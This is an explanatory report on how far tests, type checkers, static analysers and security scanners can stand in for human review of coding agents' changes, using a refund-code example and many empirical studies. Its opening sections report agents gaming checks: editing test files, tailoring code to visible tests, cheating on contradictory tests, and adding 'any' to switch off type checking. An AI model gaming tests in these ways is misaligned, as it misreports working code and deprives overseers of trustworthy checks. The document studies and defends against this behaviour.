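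Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones does not prove that a model gamed the tests. The model may have made a legitimate attempt and written a program whose parts don't work together. The distinction hardly matters to a team deciding whether to merge, because in both cases the visible tests pass and the program is broken.

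The results may overstate the problem in everyday work, though, because they come from whole systems built from scratch. The median agent pull request in Dautovi and Wu's sample changed 84 lines. Small changes leave less room for such gaps, although each must also work with the existing code. Still, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents an agent working on an existing project, the widely used date library Carbon, that shaped part of its change around what the visible tests expected.

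### Keeping the tests independent

Hiding tests from the agent is the most direct way to prevent cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they lost a useful source of feedback. A team can instead give the agent some tests and keep others for the gate, as the software company StrongDM does with its hidden scenarios. The hidden tests lose their value if the agent repeatedly sees detailed results from them. Hiding tests also won't expose the missing ownership check if nobody thought to test whether a customer can request a refund on a stranger's order.

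Protecting the test files has fewer drawbacks. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance on ordinary tasks. This was particularly effective against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less effective for models that had other ways to cheat. But a complete ban on edits would get in the way of honest work, because old tests often need updating. A more practical rule is to require a person's approval for edits to existing tests and let the agent add new ones freely. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend treating continuous-integration files the same way, with a named owner for those folders and no automatic merging of changes to them. People would then still review a small part of the code line by line.

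Instructions help too, but how much varies. On small problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger repository tasks, stricter wording cut the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a formal way to stop and call for a person lowered it further, to 9%, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Someone also has to respond when an agent stops, so some of the time saved on reading code goes to answering questions.

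None of these measures helps much if the agent has misunderstood the task. To catch a misunderstanding, someone or something else has to work out the expected behaviour separately. A person could write the tests from the task description before the agent starts, or a second agent could write them without seeing the first one's code. But two agents built on the same model may misread the description in the same way, and both will follow any mistake in it. Even correct, independent tests don't check whether the project's maintainers would want the change.

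Meta has tried a form of separate authorship on a large scale. Becker and colleagues describe a system that uses a language model to infer the purpose of each high-risk change, identify how an attempt at it could go wrong, and write tests for those risks. It looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Inferring the purpose helped, as the system found at least one such test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for a version that simply treated every change as suspect.

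A failing test of this kind shows only that behaviour has changed, which may be what the author wanted. After automated filters had removed many likely false alarms, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The study can't show what share of all bugs the system found. The system's first version inferred the purpose of a change from the code and the change's title and summary. If an agent wrote all three, any misunderstanding it had could carry over into the tests, which are supposed to be independent.

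Mutation testing has a similar limit, but it can leave little work for a human. Suppose the agent has written `days < 30` and tested only days 5 and 40. A mutation tool would change the rule to `days <= 30`, find that both tests still pass, and report that no test checks day 30. If the agent writes the missing test itself, it may build its own misreading of the rule into that test. If the tool instead asks the person who requested the feature what should happen on day 30, they can answer without reading any code. Meta's engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a change they had intended. However, mutation tools mostly alter existing code, so they are unlikely to reveal that the agent never wrote an ownership check.

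## Which mistakes do types and general static analysers rule out?

A test covers only the inputs that a person or tool chose, while a type checker's conclusions hold for every input, even though it doesn't run the program. If the checker accepts code in which `days` is a whole number, nothing a customer does on the website can make `days` hold a word or a date.

That guarantee holds only if the type system is sound, meaning that a program the checker accepts can never have the kinds of error the types are meant to prevent. A sound checker must reject everything it can't show to be safe, including some programs that would have worked. The designers of TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, gave up soundness in places so that programmers could keep their usual habits. TypeScript programmers can also give a value the type `any`, which switches off most checking for it.

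### Turning a team's rules into types

In the online shop, the refund code passes the customer's number where the order's number belongs. A type checker accepts this if both are simply whole numbers. The team can prevent the mistake by giving each its own type. In Rust, a language known for strict checking, the code might look like this (`u64` is a kind of whole number):

```
struct OrderId(u64);
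struct CustomerId(u64);

fn record_refund(order: OrderId, amount: Amount) { ... }

record_refund(customer.id, amount);
// error: expected OrderId, found CustomerId
```

The compiler checks the types and rejects the call to `record_refund`. It will reject the same mistake anywhere else in the codebase, including in code an agent writes next year. TypeScript needs slightly more work because `type OrderId = number` only gives `number` a second name. Programmers have to attach an artificial label to keep the two kinds of number apart.

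The mix-up can still happen where the code turns a bare number from a web page or database into an `OrderId`. If the code converts the customer's number by mistake, the checker will accept it. But there are usually few such conversions, so a reviewer can read those and skip the many places that use the result.

Types can also enforce the missing ownership check. The refund function could accept only an `OwnedOrder`, and the only function that creates one could first confirm that the logged-in customer placed the order. An agent that forgot the check would then have nothing valid to pass to the refund function. Similarly, the database function could accept only queries built from fixed text, with the customer's search word passed separately as data.

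Somebody has to think of these rules first, as with tests. But a test checking that one customer can't refund another's order protects only refunds, while the `OwnedOrder` type can protect every feature that requires it, such as a cancellation page added later.

Ordinary types don't catch the other three faults. `days < 30` and `days <= 30` both compare whole numbers, so the type checker accepts either. It also accepts a second card-refund routine and a 30-day window that should have been 14. More powerful type systems can express a rule about refund dates, but using them this way means writing a formal proof.

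### How many bugs do types catch?

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) sampled 400 fixed bugs from JavaScript projects on GitHub. They restored each program to its state just before the fix, added types around the faulty code and ran two type checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker reported an error for 60 of the bugs, or 15%.

For example, a function that should add two numbers might receive 3 and the text "0". JavaScript turns the 3 into text, joins the two and prints "30". Once the function's inputs have the type `number`, both checkers report the mistake.

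The developers had already committed these bugs to shared repositories, so types would have caught bugs that whatever testing and review the projects did had missed. Some projects probably did very little of either, since half had fewer than about 1,740 lines and some were personal projects. Gao and colleagues also knew from each fix where to add types, although a fully typed project would already have had most of those types. On the other hand, the count leaves out every mistake that a type checker would have exposed before the programmer committed the code.

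Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 78% were errors in implementing the specification, like the refusal on day 30. Another large group involved text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address or a malformed database query.

The bugs a type checker catches also depend on its settings. TypeScript 2.0 added an option that makes programmers handle values that might be missing. With it, TypeScript caught 22 bugs that the earlier version could not, which raised its total from 38 to 60.

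Types have a much larger effect on mistakes in handling memory. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the space reserved for a piece of data, or keep using that space after releasing it. Attackers can exploit these mistakes to take control of a device. Rust's compiler prevents them by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of data and which other parts are using it. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of code a language model might write, in which a function keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header, and then tries to read it through the old reference. The compiler rejects this function but accepts a version that copies the header before deleting it.

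Google uses Rust alongside C and C++ in Android, its phone operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, which Google fixed before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had close to 1,000 per million lines.

The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single vulnerability and people have had less time to find faults in the newer code. Even with six vulnerabilities, though, it would be more than 800 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Differences in age or authorship seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

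Google's other figures show smaller differences, which are easier to explain in other ways. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. Many of the same developers wrote both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody assigned the languages at random, and developers may have kept the harder jobs in C++. Vander Stoep suspects that growing experience with Rust explains the large improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024.

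About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers may do things the compiler can't verify. The one vulnerability came from such code. Vander Stoep suggests that extra scrutiny is one reason these blocks have been safer than expected. Because programmers have to mark them, reviewers know which 4% to read most closely for memory faults.

### Types in agents' code

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) argues that types become more useful as AI tools write more of the code, because they set shared rules that all code must meet, whatever its source. Language models do make the kinds of mistake that type checkers catch. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that forcing models to follow TypeScript's type rules as they wrote code cut compiler errors by 75% on one set of problems and 56% on another. Enforcing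 only the language's grammar would have cut them by at most 9% and 5%.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven more recent models on Rust tasks that often produce compiler errors. The models translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small programs using library functions that had recently changed. Without feedback from the compiler, an average of 66% of their answers failed to compile. When the researchers sent the compiler's messages back to the model and let it try again, the figure fell to 21%. It fell further, to 13%, when they checked the code while the model was still writing it.

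Code that compiles can still be wrong, of course. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the translation task:

| Compiler feedback | Doesn't compile | Compiles but fails the tests | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 16.2% | 32.0% |
| After each attempt | 7.5% | 31.5% | 61.0% |
| Also during writing | 2.6% | 35.1% | 62.3% |

Compiler feedback nearly doubled the share of answers that passed the tests, which is a good reason to use it. But in all three rows, only about two-thirds of the answers that compiled also passed, so a successful compile was no better a sign that the program worked with feedback than without it. That proportion would probably be higher for everyday changes, because the tasks were deliberately difficult.

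Even Rust programs that compile can crash. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 programs that failed to compile or failed while running, written in four languages by seven mostly small or older models. Rust had the most failures of both kinds, with 23,416 when compiling and 11,038 when running. If a Rust program asks for the tenth item in a list of five, it normally stops with an error instead of reading whatever lies next in memory. This prevents a security hole, but the program still fails for its user.

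Agents can also write code that bypasses the type checker. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving changes to TypeScript types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, against 0.24 for people. They also used assertions more often. An assertion makes the checker assume that a value has a certain type or isn't missing, and if the assumption is wrong, the program may fail when it runs.

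Part of this gap may come from the size of the changes, since the study counted uses per pull request rather than per line. The agents also differed, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it. But a team can't treat a passing type check as strong evidence if the agent can use `any` to turn off the check wherever its code would fail. The team could automatically block new uses of `any` unless a person approves them, as it might for edits to existing tests.

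The programmer Armin Ronacher is more sceptical about how much agents gain from types. He found that agents write types but largely ignore them, and that adding a type check to their working loop made the results worse. An agent would get the program running, discover the type errors late, and then use up much of its limited working memory fixing them. A Rust program with a type error can't run until the agent fixes it, whereas TypeScript code can often run with type errors still in place. This difference could explain why his findings seem to conflict with the Rust results. A team that relies on types to reduce reading therefore has to require code to pass the type check before accepting it, even if the agent doesn't run the check while it works.

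### How bug finders work

A type checker enforces rules that programmers have expressed in the code, while a general-purpose bug finder comes with its own list of suspicious code to look for. SonarQube, one of the most popular bug finders, had 618 rules for Java when Cui, Xie and colleagues examined it in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024).

The simplest rules match patterns in the structure of the code. In Java, for example, `==` tests whether two pieces of text are the same object in memory, but the programmer usually wants to know whether they contain the same characters. A rule can flag every such comparison. Data-flow analysis follows values through the program, and can detect a database connection that the code opens but sometimes fails to close. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and follows the program's branches, recording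 what must be true on each one.

Abstract interpretation runs the program on rough descriptions of values, such as "a positive number" or "possibly missing", instead of the values themselves. Suppose an order has no delivery date until the parcel arrives. The analyser would describe the date as possibly missing and warn if the refund code counts the days since delivery without checking that the date exists.

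That warning could be a false alarm. Perhaps the website offers refunds only on delivered orders, but that rule is in another program that the analyser doesn't check. An analyser that reports every possible fault leaves developers to sort through many such false alarms, while one that reports only the likely faults misses some real ones. No analyser can avoid both problems for every program, because no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave.

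This trade-off is between recall, the share of real faults that a tool reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real faults. Designers of general bug finders usually accept lower recall to keep false alarms tolerable. Unlike a sound type checker, these tools can therefore miss a fault of the kind they are built to detect.

### How much do bug finders miss?

Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three bug finders (SpotBugs, Google's Error Prone and Meta's Infer) on 594 known bugs from real Java projects. Together the tools found 27, or 4.5%, according to *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2021). Like the JavaScript bugs, all 594 had already made it into the projects' code, so the figure leaves out any that developers caught earlier. Cui and colleagues say that most of the bugs missed in such studies either matched no existing rule or depended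 on knowledge of the particular application.

Even when a tool flags the right line, a developer may not recognise the bug from the warning. Trautsch and colleagues describe an older study of three tools in which even the best performers often gave very generic warnings.

Trautsch and colleagues also asked whether a file with many warnings is more likely to contain a bug. They ran PMD, a Java analyser that checks style as well as common mistakes, on the history of 23 open-source projects. Files where developers had just introduced a bug had no more warnings per line than the rest of the project. Bug-inducing changes had slightly more warnings than other changes on a few measures, but the difference was negligible. A change that produces no PMD warnings is therefore hardly any safer to merge unread than one that produces several.

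Some misses come from mistakes in the tools. Cui and colleagues studied 350 errors that the developers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube had confirmed and fixed, of which 270 were false alarms and 80 were missed faults. Missed faults are probably under-represented, since users rarely notice a missing warning. The most common cause, at 36%, was a case the rule's author had overlooked. Another 29% involved language features or libraries the tool didn't handle. One PMD rule reported a problem in code containing `42` but missed the same problem when the number was written as `(42)`.

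Warnings are also useful only if someone acts on them. A long list of warnings about old code is easy to ignore, especially if many are false. Google's Tricorder system and Meta's Infer instead show warnings on a proposed change during review, when the author still remembers the code and is already revising it. An agent can also respond to warnings then, but it may act on false ones and change correct code.

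### What reviewers can stop checking

A reviewer can safely stop looking for a mistake if the checks rule out that whole class of mistakes, and if the team controls the ways around them. Types can do this for several classes:

| Reviewers can stop looking for | If the team uses | And someone still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt function names and arguments of the wrong type | A type checker as a required gate | New uses of `any` and type assertions |
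| Mixed-up order and customer numbers | A separate type for each | Code that converts bare numbers into those types |
| Failures to handle a missing value | Strict checks for missing values | Assertions that a value is present |
| Reads and writes outside the program's own memory | A memory-safe language such as Rust | `unsafe` blocks and any parts written in C or C++ |

Changes to the checker's settings, like changes to the continuous-integration files, need a person's approval because an agent could otherwise turn off strict checks for missing values.

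General bug finders rarely justify dropping a whole class of mistakes from review, because they may miss some of those mistakes. They are still worth running, since they take little effort to use and find some bugs that people miss. Security scanners work in similar ways but look for a narrower set of faults, such as the unsafe query in the refund search.

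## How many real vulnerabilities do security scanners detect?

The refund search puts customers' input directly into a database query. A general bug finder could flag every query that a program assembles from pieces of text, but many of those are harmless because no outsider controls the pieces. Security scanners try to report only the dangerous ones, usually with taint analysis, which marks data from outside the program as untrusted and follows it through the code.

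### How taint analysis finds the unsafe query

Suppose the agent wrote the search in Python like this, where `my_refunds` is the start of a query that selects the customer's own refunds:

```
word = request.args["word"]
condition = "reason = '" + word + "'"
query = my_refunds + " AND " + condition
db.execute(query)
```

If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the finished query matches every refund in the database, and the page lists other customers' refunds. A scanner can detect this in four steps:

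1. **Source.** The scanner has a list of places where an attacker may control the data. `request.args` holds what the visitor typed, so the scanner marks `word` as tainted.
2. **Path.** `condition` contains `word`, and `query` contains `condition`, so the mark spreads to both. It would also spread through other functions and files, as far as the scanner can follow the data.
3. **Sanitiser.** Another list covers operations that make data safe, such as a function that neutralises quotation marks. If `word` had gone through one of these, the scanner would have removed the mark.
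4. **Sink.** `db.execute` is on a list of operations that are dangerous with untrusted data. `query` is still tainted when it gets there, so the scanner reports a vulnerability and shows the path.

The repair is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the word separately, as data.

A scanner makes mistakes when any of these lists is incomplete. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) examined 15 vulnerabilities in Python projects. In four of them, the dangerous operation was inside one of the project's own helper functions, such as `exec_cmd()`, which the two scanners in the study did not recognise as a sink. When a sanitiser is missing from the list, the scanner instead reports code that is already safe.

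Scanners also look for only some kinds of weakness. By default, GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, runs 491 security queries covering 166 types of weakness, and an extended setting adds 135 queries and 35 types (*CodeQL 2.24.0*, 2026). The standard catalogue of weaknesses has more than 900 entries. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers and found that most concentrate on a few well-known weaknesses, such as injection (the fault in the refund search) and memory-handling mistakes.

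### Why scanners overlook missing access checks

The refund code also lets any customer with an account refund a stranger's order. Taint analysis doesn't help find this flaw. The customer must say which order to refund, so the order number travels from the web request to the refund function even in correct code. The only difference in the faulty code is a missing check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

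Whether a shop's refund code needs to check who owns an order depends on the shop's rules. A customer may refund only their own orders, while a support agent may refund anyone's. A warehouse worker may need to see every order but refund none. A scanner has no information about these rules, so it can't distinguish a missing check from a deliberate permission.

Three of Majumdar's 15 vulnerabilities involved a missing check. In one project, more than 200 endpoints lacked a permission check, but the only relevant warning was about a password-like key in the source code, which was a minor part of the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) ran five scanners on code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities. Of the 38 changes that involved access control, only one got a warning of the right type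 in the vulnerable code.

Scanners can detect some missing checks, so Majumdar slightly overstates the problem in saying that no scanner reacts to the absence of a check. CodeQL, for example, has a query for web requests that may lack protection against forgery. This works because nearly every website needs the same protection. A team can write a similar rule for its own code, such as "any function that issues a refund must first call `require_owner`". But as with the `OwnedOrder` type, somebody has to think about who may refund an order before the rule can be written.

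### Detection rates on real code

Many older studies measured scanners' recall on synthetic code, in which experts or programs had planted simple flaws. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) write in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* that scanners often detect around 80% of these flaws. They wanted to know whether the tools do as well on flaws programmers made by accident.

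They ran five free scanners and a commercial one on 1.15 million lines of C and C++ containing 192 vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They then scored the results in four ways:

| What counts as a detection | Missed by the best single scanner | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
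| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The same scanner, run on the same code, missed between 47% and 80% of vulnerabilities depending only on the scoring rule. The most lenient rule counts a warning as a detection even if the vulnerability is 50 lines further down, so it can credit a scanner for a lucky match. Combining scanners detected more vulnerabilities under every rule, but also flagged an extra 15% of all functions. CodeQL's results were worse than they might have been because it ran for two weeks on one group of programs without producing any results, and the researchers counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as missed.

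Studies of other languages also find low detection rates. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested seven Java scanners on 165 vulnerabilities. Individual scanners detected 12.7% with the correct type, and 70.9% went undetected by all seven. In their 2024 paper *Semgrep*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues tested four scanners on production code with known vulnerabilities. Individual scanners detected between 11.2% and 26.5%, and all four together detected 38.8%.

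Bennett and colleagues then studied the vulnerabilities the tools had missed and wrote new rules for Semgrep, a scanner that users can easily extend. Its detection rate rose from about 16% to 44.7%, higher than the four tools' combined rate. The improvement would probably be smaller on unfamiliar code, since the new rules came from studying known misses. Still, the result suggests that scanners miss many vulnerabilities because they lack rules that a team can add, rather than because of a limit of static analysis.

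The lowest rate comes from a 2026 study by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 published vulnerabilities. CodeQL detected 171 of them, or 4.3%. A version released before the fix could already have detected 83 of those. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) note in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* that updates did not always help, since CodeQL stopped detecting 21 of the vulnerabilities it had detected after a change of version.

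These figures depend on the programming language and on how strictly warnings are scored. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the CodeQL Ecosystem*, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) counted a warning only if it described a weakness similar to the known vulnerability, appeared near the lines that the fix changed, and disappeared after the fix. By this standard, CodeQL's recent accuracy was about 2% for C and C++ but above 20% for JavaScript and Python.

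Detection rates of 4% in one study and 53% in another therefore do not mean that one scanner is 13 times better. The stricter rules are more informative for a team that wants to stop reading changes. A warning about something else in the same function may lead a careful developer to the vulnerability, but an agent could fix only what the warning describes and leave the vulnerability in place.

### Scanning one change at a time

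Most of these studies scanned complete versions of programs, whereas a check on new code has to work on a single change. Charoenwet and colleagues studied 815 changes to C and C++ projects that had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities. Flawfinder, a simple scanner that looks for risky function names and patterns, gave a warning somewhere in a vulnerable file for 89% of the changes. It gave a warning in a vulnerable function for 52%, and one that also matched the general type of vulnerability for 38%. Among changes with an identifiable vulnerable function, 22% got no warning in such a function from any of the five scanners tested.

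The researchers also read 400 of the warnings the scanners gave in vulnerable functions. Only 7% concerned the actual vulnerability and the right line, while 76% were unrelated to it. The rest matched the problem or the line, but not both. The 52% figure therefore greatly overstates how often a developer would learn about the vulnerability from the warning.

The scanners missed some vulnerabilities even though they had rules for those types of weakness. For example, CodeQL could detect unsafe checks of a website's security certificate in programs that used the OpenSSL library, but it missed a similar mistake in code that used Windows functions.

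Warnings may still help people decide what to read first. Charoenwet and colleagues simulated a reviewer who starts with the functions that have the most CodeQL warnings per line. This reviewer would reach the first vulnerable function after reading about 13% fewer lines than one who read the files in order. That saving is modest, and it only helps if the reviewer recognises the vulnerability.

Checking each change separately can also miss a vulnerability that builds up over several changes. One pull request might add a helper function that runs any database query it is given, and the shop might at first use it only with fixed text. A month later, another pull request might pass a customer's search word to it. Someone who reads only the later diff would see a call to what looks like an ordinary helper.

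All 15 of Majumdar's vulnerabilities are of this kind, each built up over at least two harmless-looking changes. Half took 58 days or more to develop. Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, gave a relevant warning on an individual change in only two cases. In one, developers were likely to ignore the warning because the change's title described it as a security fix. In the other, the warning was about the key in the project with 200 unprotected addresses.

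Even with all the code present, the scanners detected only four of the 15 vulnerabilities. The main problem therefore can't be a lack of project history, though Majumdar argues that scanners need to remember it. The two scanners lacked suitable rules or could not follow the data far enough. CodeQL traces data more deeply and might have done better, but Majumdar did not test it. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, so 13% is not a general detection rate. A gate should still scan the whole program as it would be after the merge, not just the diff.

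### Why most warnings are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate scanner can give mostly false alarms, because vulnerable code is rare. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and 10 of them are vulnerable. A scanner with a recall of 50% flags five of the vulnerable functions. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
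| Vulnerable functions | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Safe functions | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

The scanner's precision is therefore 5 out of 104, or 4.8%. A developer would have to dismiss about 20 false alarms for every real vulnerability the scanner finds.

A clean result is not very informative either, since it only lowers the chance that a randomly chosen function is vulnerable from 1% to about 0.56% (5 in 896). A team that merges every unflagged function without reading it still lets through half the vulnerabilities.

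Raising recall to 100% would find the other five but would only increase precision to about 9%. Lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise precision to about 34%, with recall still at 50%. Precision is lower when vulnerabilities are rarer. In the programs Lipp and colleagues studied, only 0.4% of functions contained a known vulnerability. At that rate, precision in the example would be about 2%.

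In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java programs. The ten queries with the most false alarms produced 19,456 of them and detected eight known vulnerabilities. About 60% of these false alarms came from one query, which looks for user input in a program's logs.

This is an extreme case, as the researchers chose the noisiest queries. They also initially treated every alert that didn't match the known vulnerability as false, although some might have pointed to other real problems. When they read a sample of 500 alerts, the most common cause of false alarms, at 37%, was a check or sanitiser that CodeQL had missed. Another 29% were in code that posed no real danger, such as tests, and 28% involved data that an attacker couldn't control.

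Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the queries to recognise these patterns. This removed 82% of the false alarms they had read, but only 16% of all results from the ten queries, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. It also removed one of the eight detections of real vulnerabilities. Two coding agents could adapt the rewritten queries to new cases in 56% and 62% of attempts, compared with 28% when they had no examples. Agents could therefore help tune a scanner. But a change that makes a scanner report fewer results can also hide a real vulnerability, so a person should approve it, as with changes to the tests.

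For some weaknesses, a team can avoid the problem of false alarms by banning the risky pattern altogether. The shop could block any new database query that joins pieces of text, whether or not an attacker controls them. Some blocked queries would be harmless, but an agent can rewrite them with placeholders in seconds. CodeQL's rule for this pattern gave 334 false alerts in 37 of the Java projects, or about nine per project, which is manageable to fix once. Reviewers could then stop looking for the fault in the refund search and read only the exceptions to the ban. A team can't ban the missing ownership check in the same way, because it has no risky pattern to prohibit.

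### Vulnerable and fixed versions look alike

Recall alone can make a scanner look better than it is, since one that flagged every file would detect every vulnerability. Tang and colleagues therefore tested whether scanners could tell vulnerable code from fixed code. They used 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions from 1,116 C and C++ projects, from 2016 to 2025. They counted a version as flagged if the scanner gave at least one relevant warning in the files that the fix had changed.

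| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's recall and false-alarm rate both almost tripled between 2021 and 2026. Tang and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen vulnerable version had more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. The scanners scored between 49.5% and 52.6%, where chance would be 50%. The 2024 release of Infer scored highest, but it flagged only a tenth of the vulnerable versions, and the advantage disappeared in the next release.

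A warning near a vulnerability can be mistaken for a detection, as in one example from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. The vulnerability involved an empty value in a web request, and the developers fixed it by rejecting such requests. CodeQL had warned about a possible numerical overflow nearby, and it gave the same warning after the fix because the fix had not changed that line.

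This test is hard on scanners because a vulnerable file and its fixed version are mostly identical, so a correct warning about a second flaw would appear in both and count as a false alarm in the fixed one. The warnings may still be useful, but the results show that the absence of warnings in a file is almost no evidence about whether it contains a particular vulnerability, which a team would need to know before merging the file without reading it.

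The study also found that Semgrep reported success on every case, although in 79% of them its logs contained messages about code it couldn't parse or rules that timed out. A gate that checks only the final status would accept all of these scans, even though they may be incomplete.

### Vulnerabilities that never reach the data

The main objection to these studies is that they use published vulnerabilities, which are the ones that escaped whatever checks the projects had. Suppose programmers make 100 injection mistakes and a scanner detects 60 before the merge. The programmers fix those 60, and the other 40 ship and end up on the CVE list. Researchers who later run the same scanner on those 40 will detect none, although its real recall was 60%.

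Scanners lead developers to fix problems before merging code. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, reports that developers resolved scanner findings in an average of 4.8 days when the scan ran on a pull request and 43 days when it ran on the whole repository. Studies of published vulnerabilities would not include the flaws that developers removed before merging.

How much this distorts the results depends on how many projects were using the scanners. Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel examined the automated workflows of more than 40,000 repositories. In 2025, the share running CodeQL ranged from 5% for Rust to 31% for Go, and it was 16% for both Python and C or C++. Most projects therefore hadn't filtered their code through CodeQL, and even fewer had in earlier years. The 83 vulnerabilities that an existing version could have caught also suggest limited filtering, since people on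 those projects either didn't run the scanner or didn't act on its warnings. But Lipp and colleagues cite a study in which 77% of open-source projects used some kind of static analyser, so other tools had probably removed some of the easy cases.

Another bias favours the scanners, because their developers can study published vulnerabilities and write rules for them. A new version may therefore do better on old vulnerabilities than on undiscovered ones. Of the 171 vulnerabilities that CodeQL detected, 88 were detectable only by versions released after the fix. These studies can't show whether the true recall on new code is higher or lower than the published rates.

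The objection also applies to human reviewers. In projects that used code review, reviewers had also missed the published vulnerabilities, and few of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted were about security. A scanner that detects a fifth of these vulnerabilities is therefore worth running. But the data exclude vulnerabilities that reviewers caught before the merge. Those presumably included some missing access checks, which a team that stopped reading the code would release.

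## Can code meet its specification and still be wrong?

Suppose the online shop's developers fix every fault in the refund code except the last. The code now accepts requests up to and including day 30, as specified, but the business meant to allow only 14 days.

This question involves the program, the specification (the written task) and the intent (the policy the business had in mind). Verification checks the program against the specification. Validation checks that the specification and the product are what users need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual way of telling them apart, from 1984: verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?"

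Boehm's longer definitions are less clear. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) quotes one that defines validation as checking finished software for compliance with its requirements. If the requirements are whatever someone wrote down, the 30-day window would pass validation. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter about the Space Shuttle's software, avoids this problem by defining validation as showing that the system meets its operational goals.

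Three tests of the refund window show the difference:

| Day of request | The business wants | The task requires | The code does | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 20 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |

The day-20 test passes because its author took the expected result from the task. Type checks and proofs have the same limit, since they also compare the program only with what a person or agent wrote down.

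The wrong figure could also come from the agent. If the task had said only "within the refund window", the agent might have guessed 30 days and used that figure in both the code and the tests. The automated checks would all pass, but a careful reviewer could notice that nothing in the task supported the figure.

Reading every line may not help when the task itself gives 30 days, because a reviewer who compares the code with the task will find that they agree. That comparison is also verification, done by hand. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to know the shop's policy or ask someone who does. The National Academies chapter similarly says that independent checking teams must form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers.

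Sometimes the intent is recorded elsewhere. If the shop's published returns policy gives customers 14 days, a machine could compare it with the task and report a conflict. Someone with authority over the policy would still have to decide which document was right.

### The test oracle problem

A computer can generate thousands of refund requests in seconds, but testers also need a way to determine whether the shop should have accepted each one. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They found that researchers had paid much less attention to it than to generating test inputs, and had made less progress on it.

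They define a test oracle as a function *D*. Its input, *a*, is a record of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and its output is true if that behaviour is acceptable. They compare *D* with an imaginary oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. Two properties follow:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, meaning that everything *D* accepts really is correct.
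- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, meaning that *D* accepts everything that is correct.

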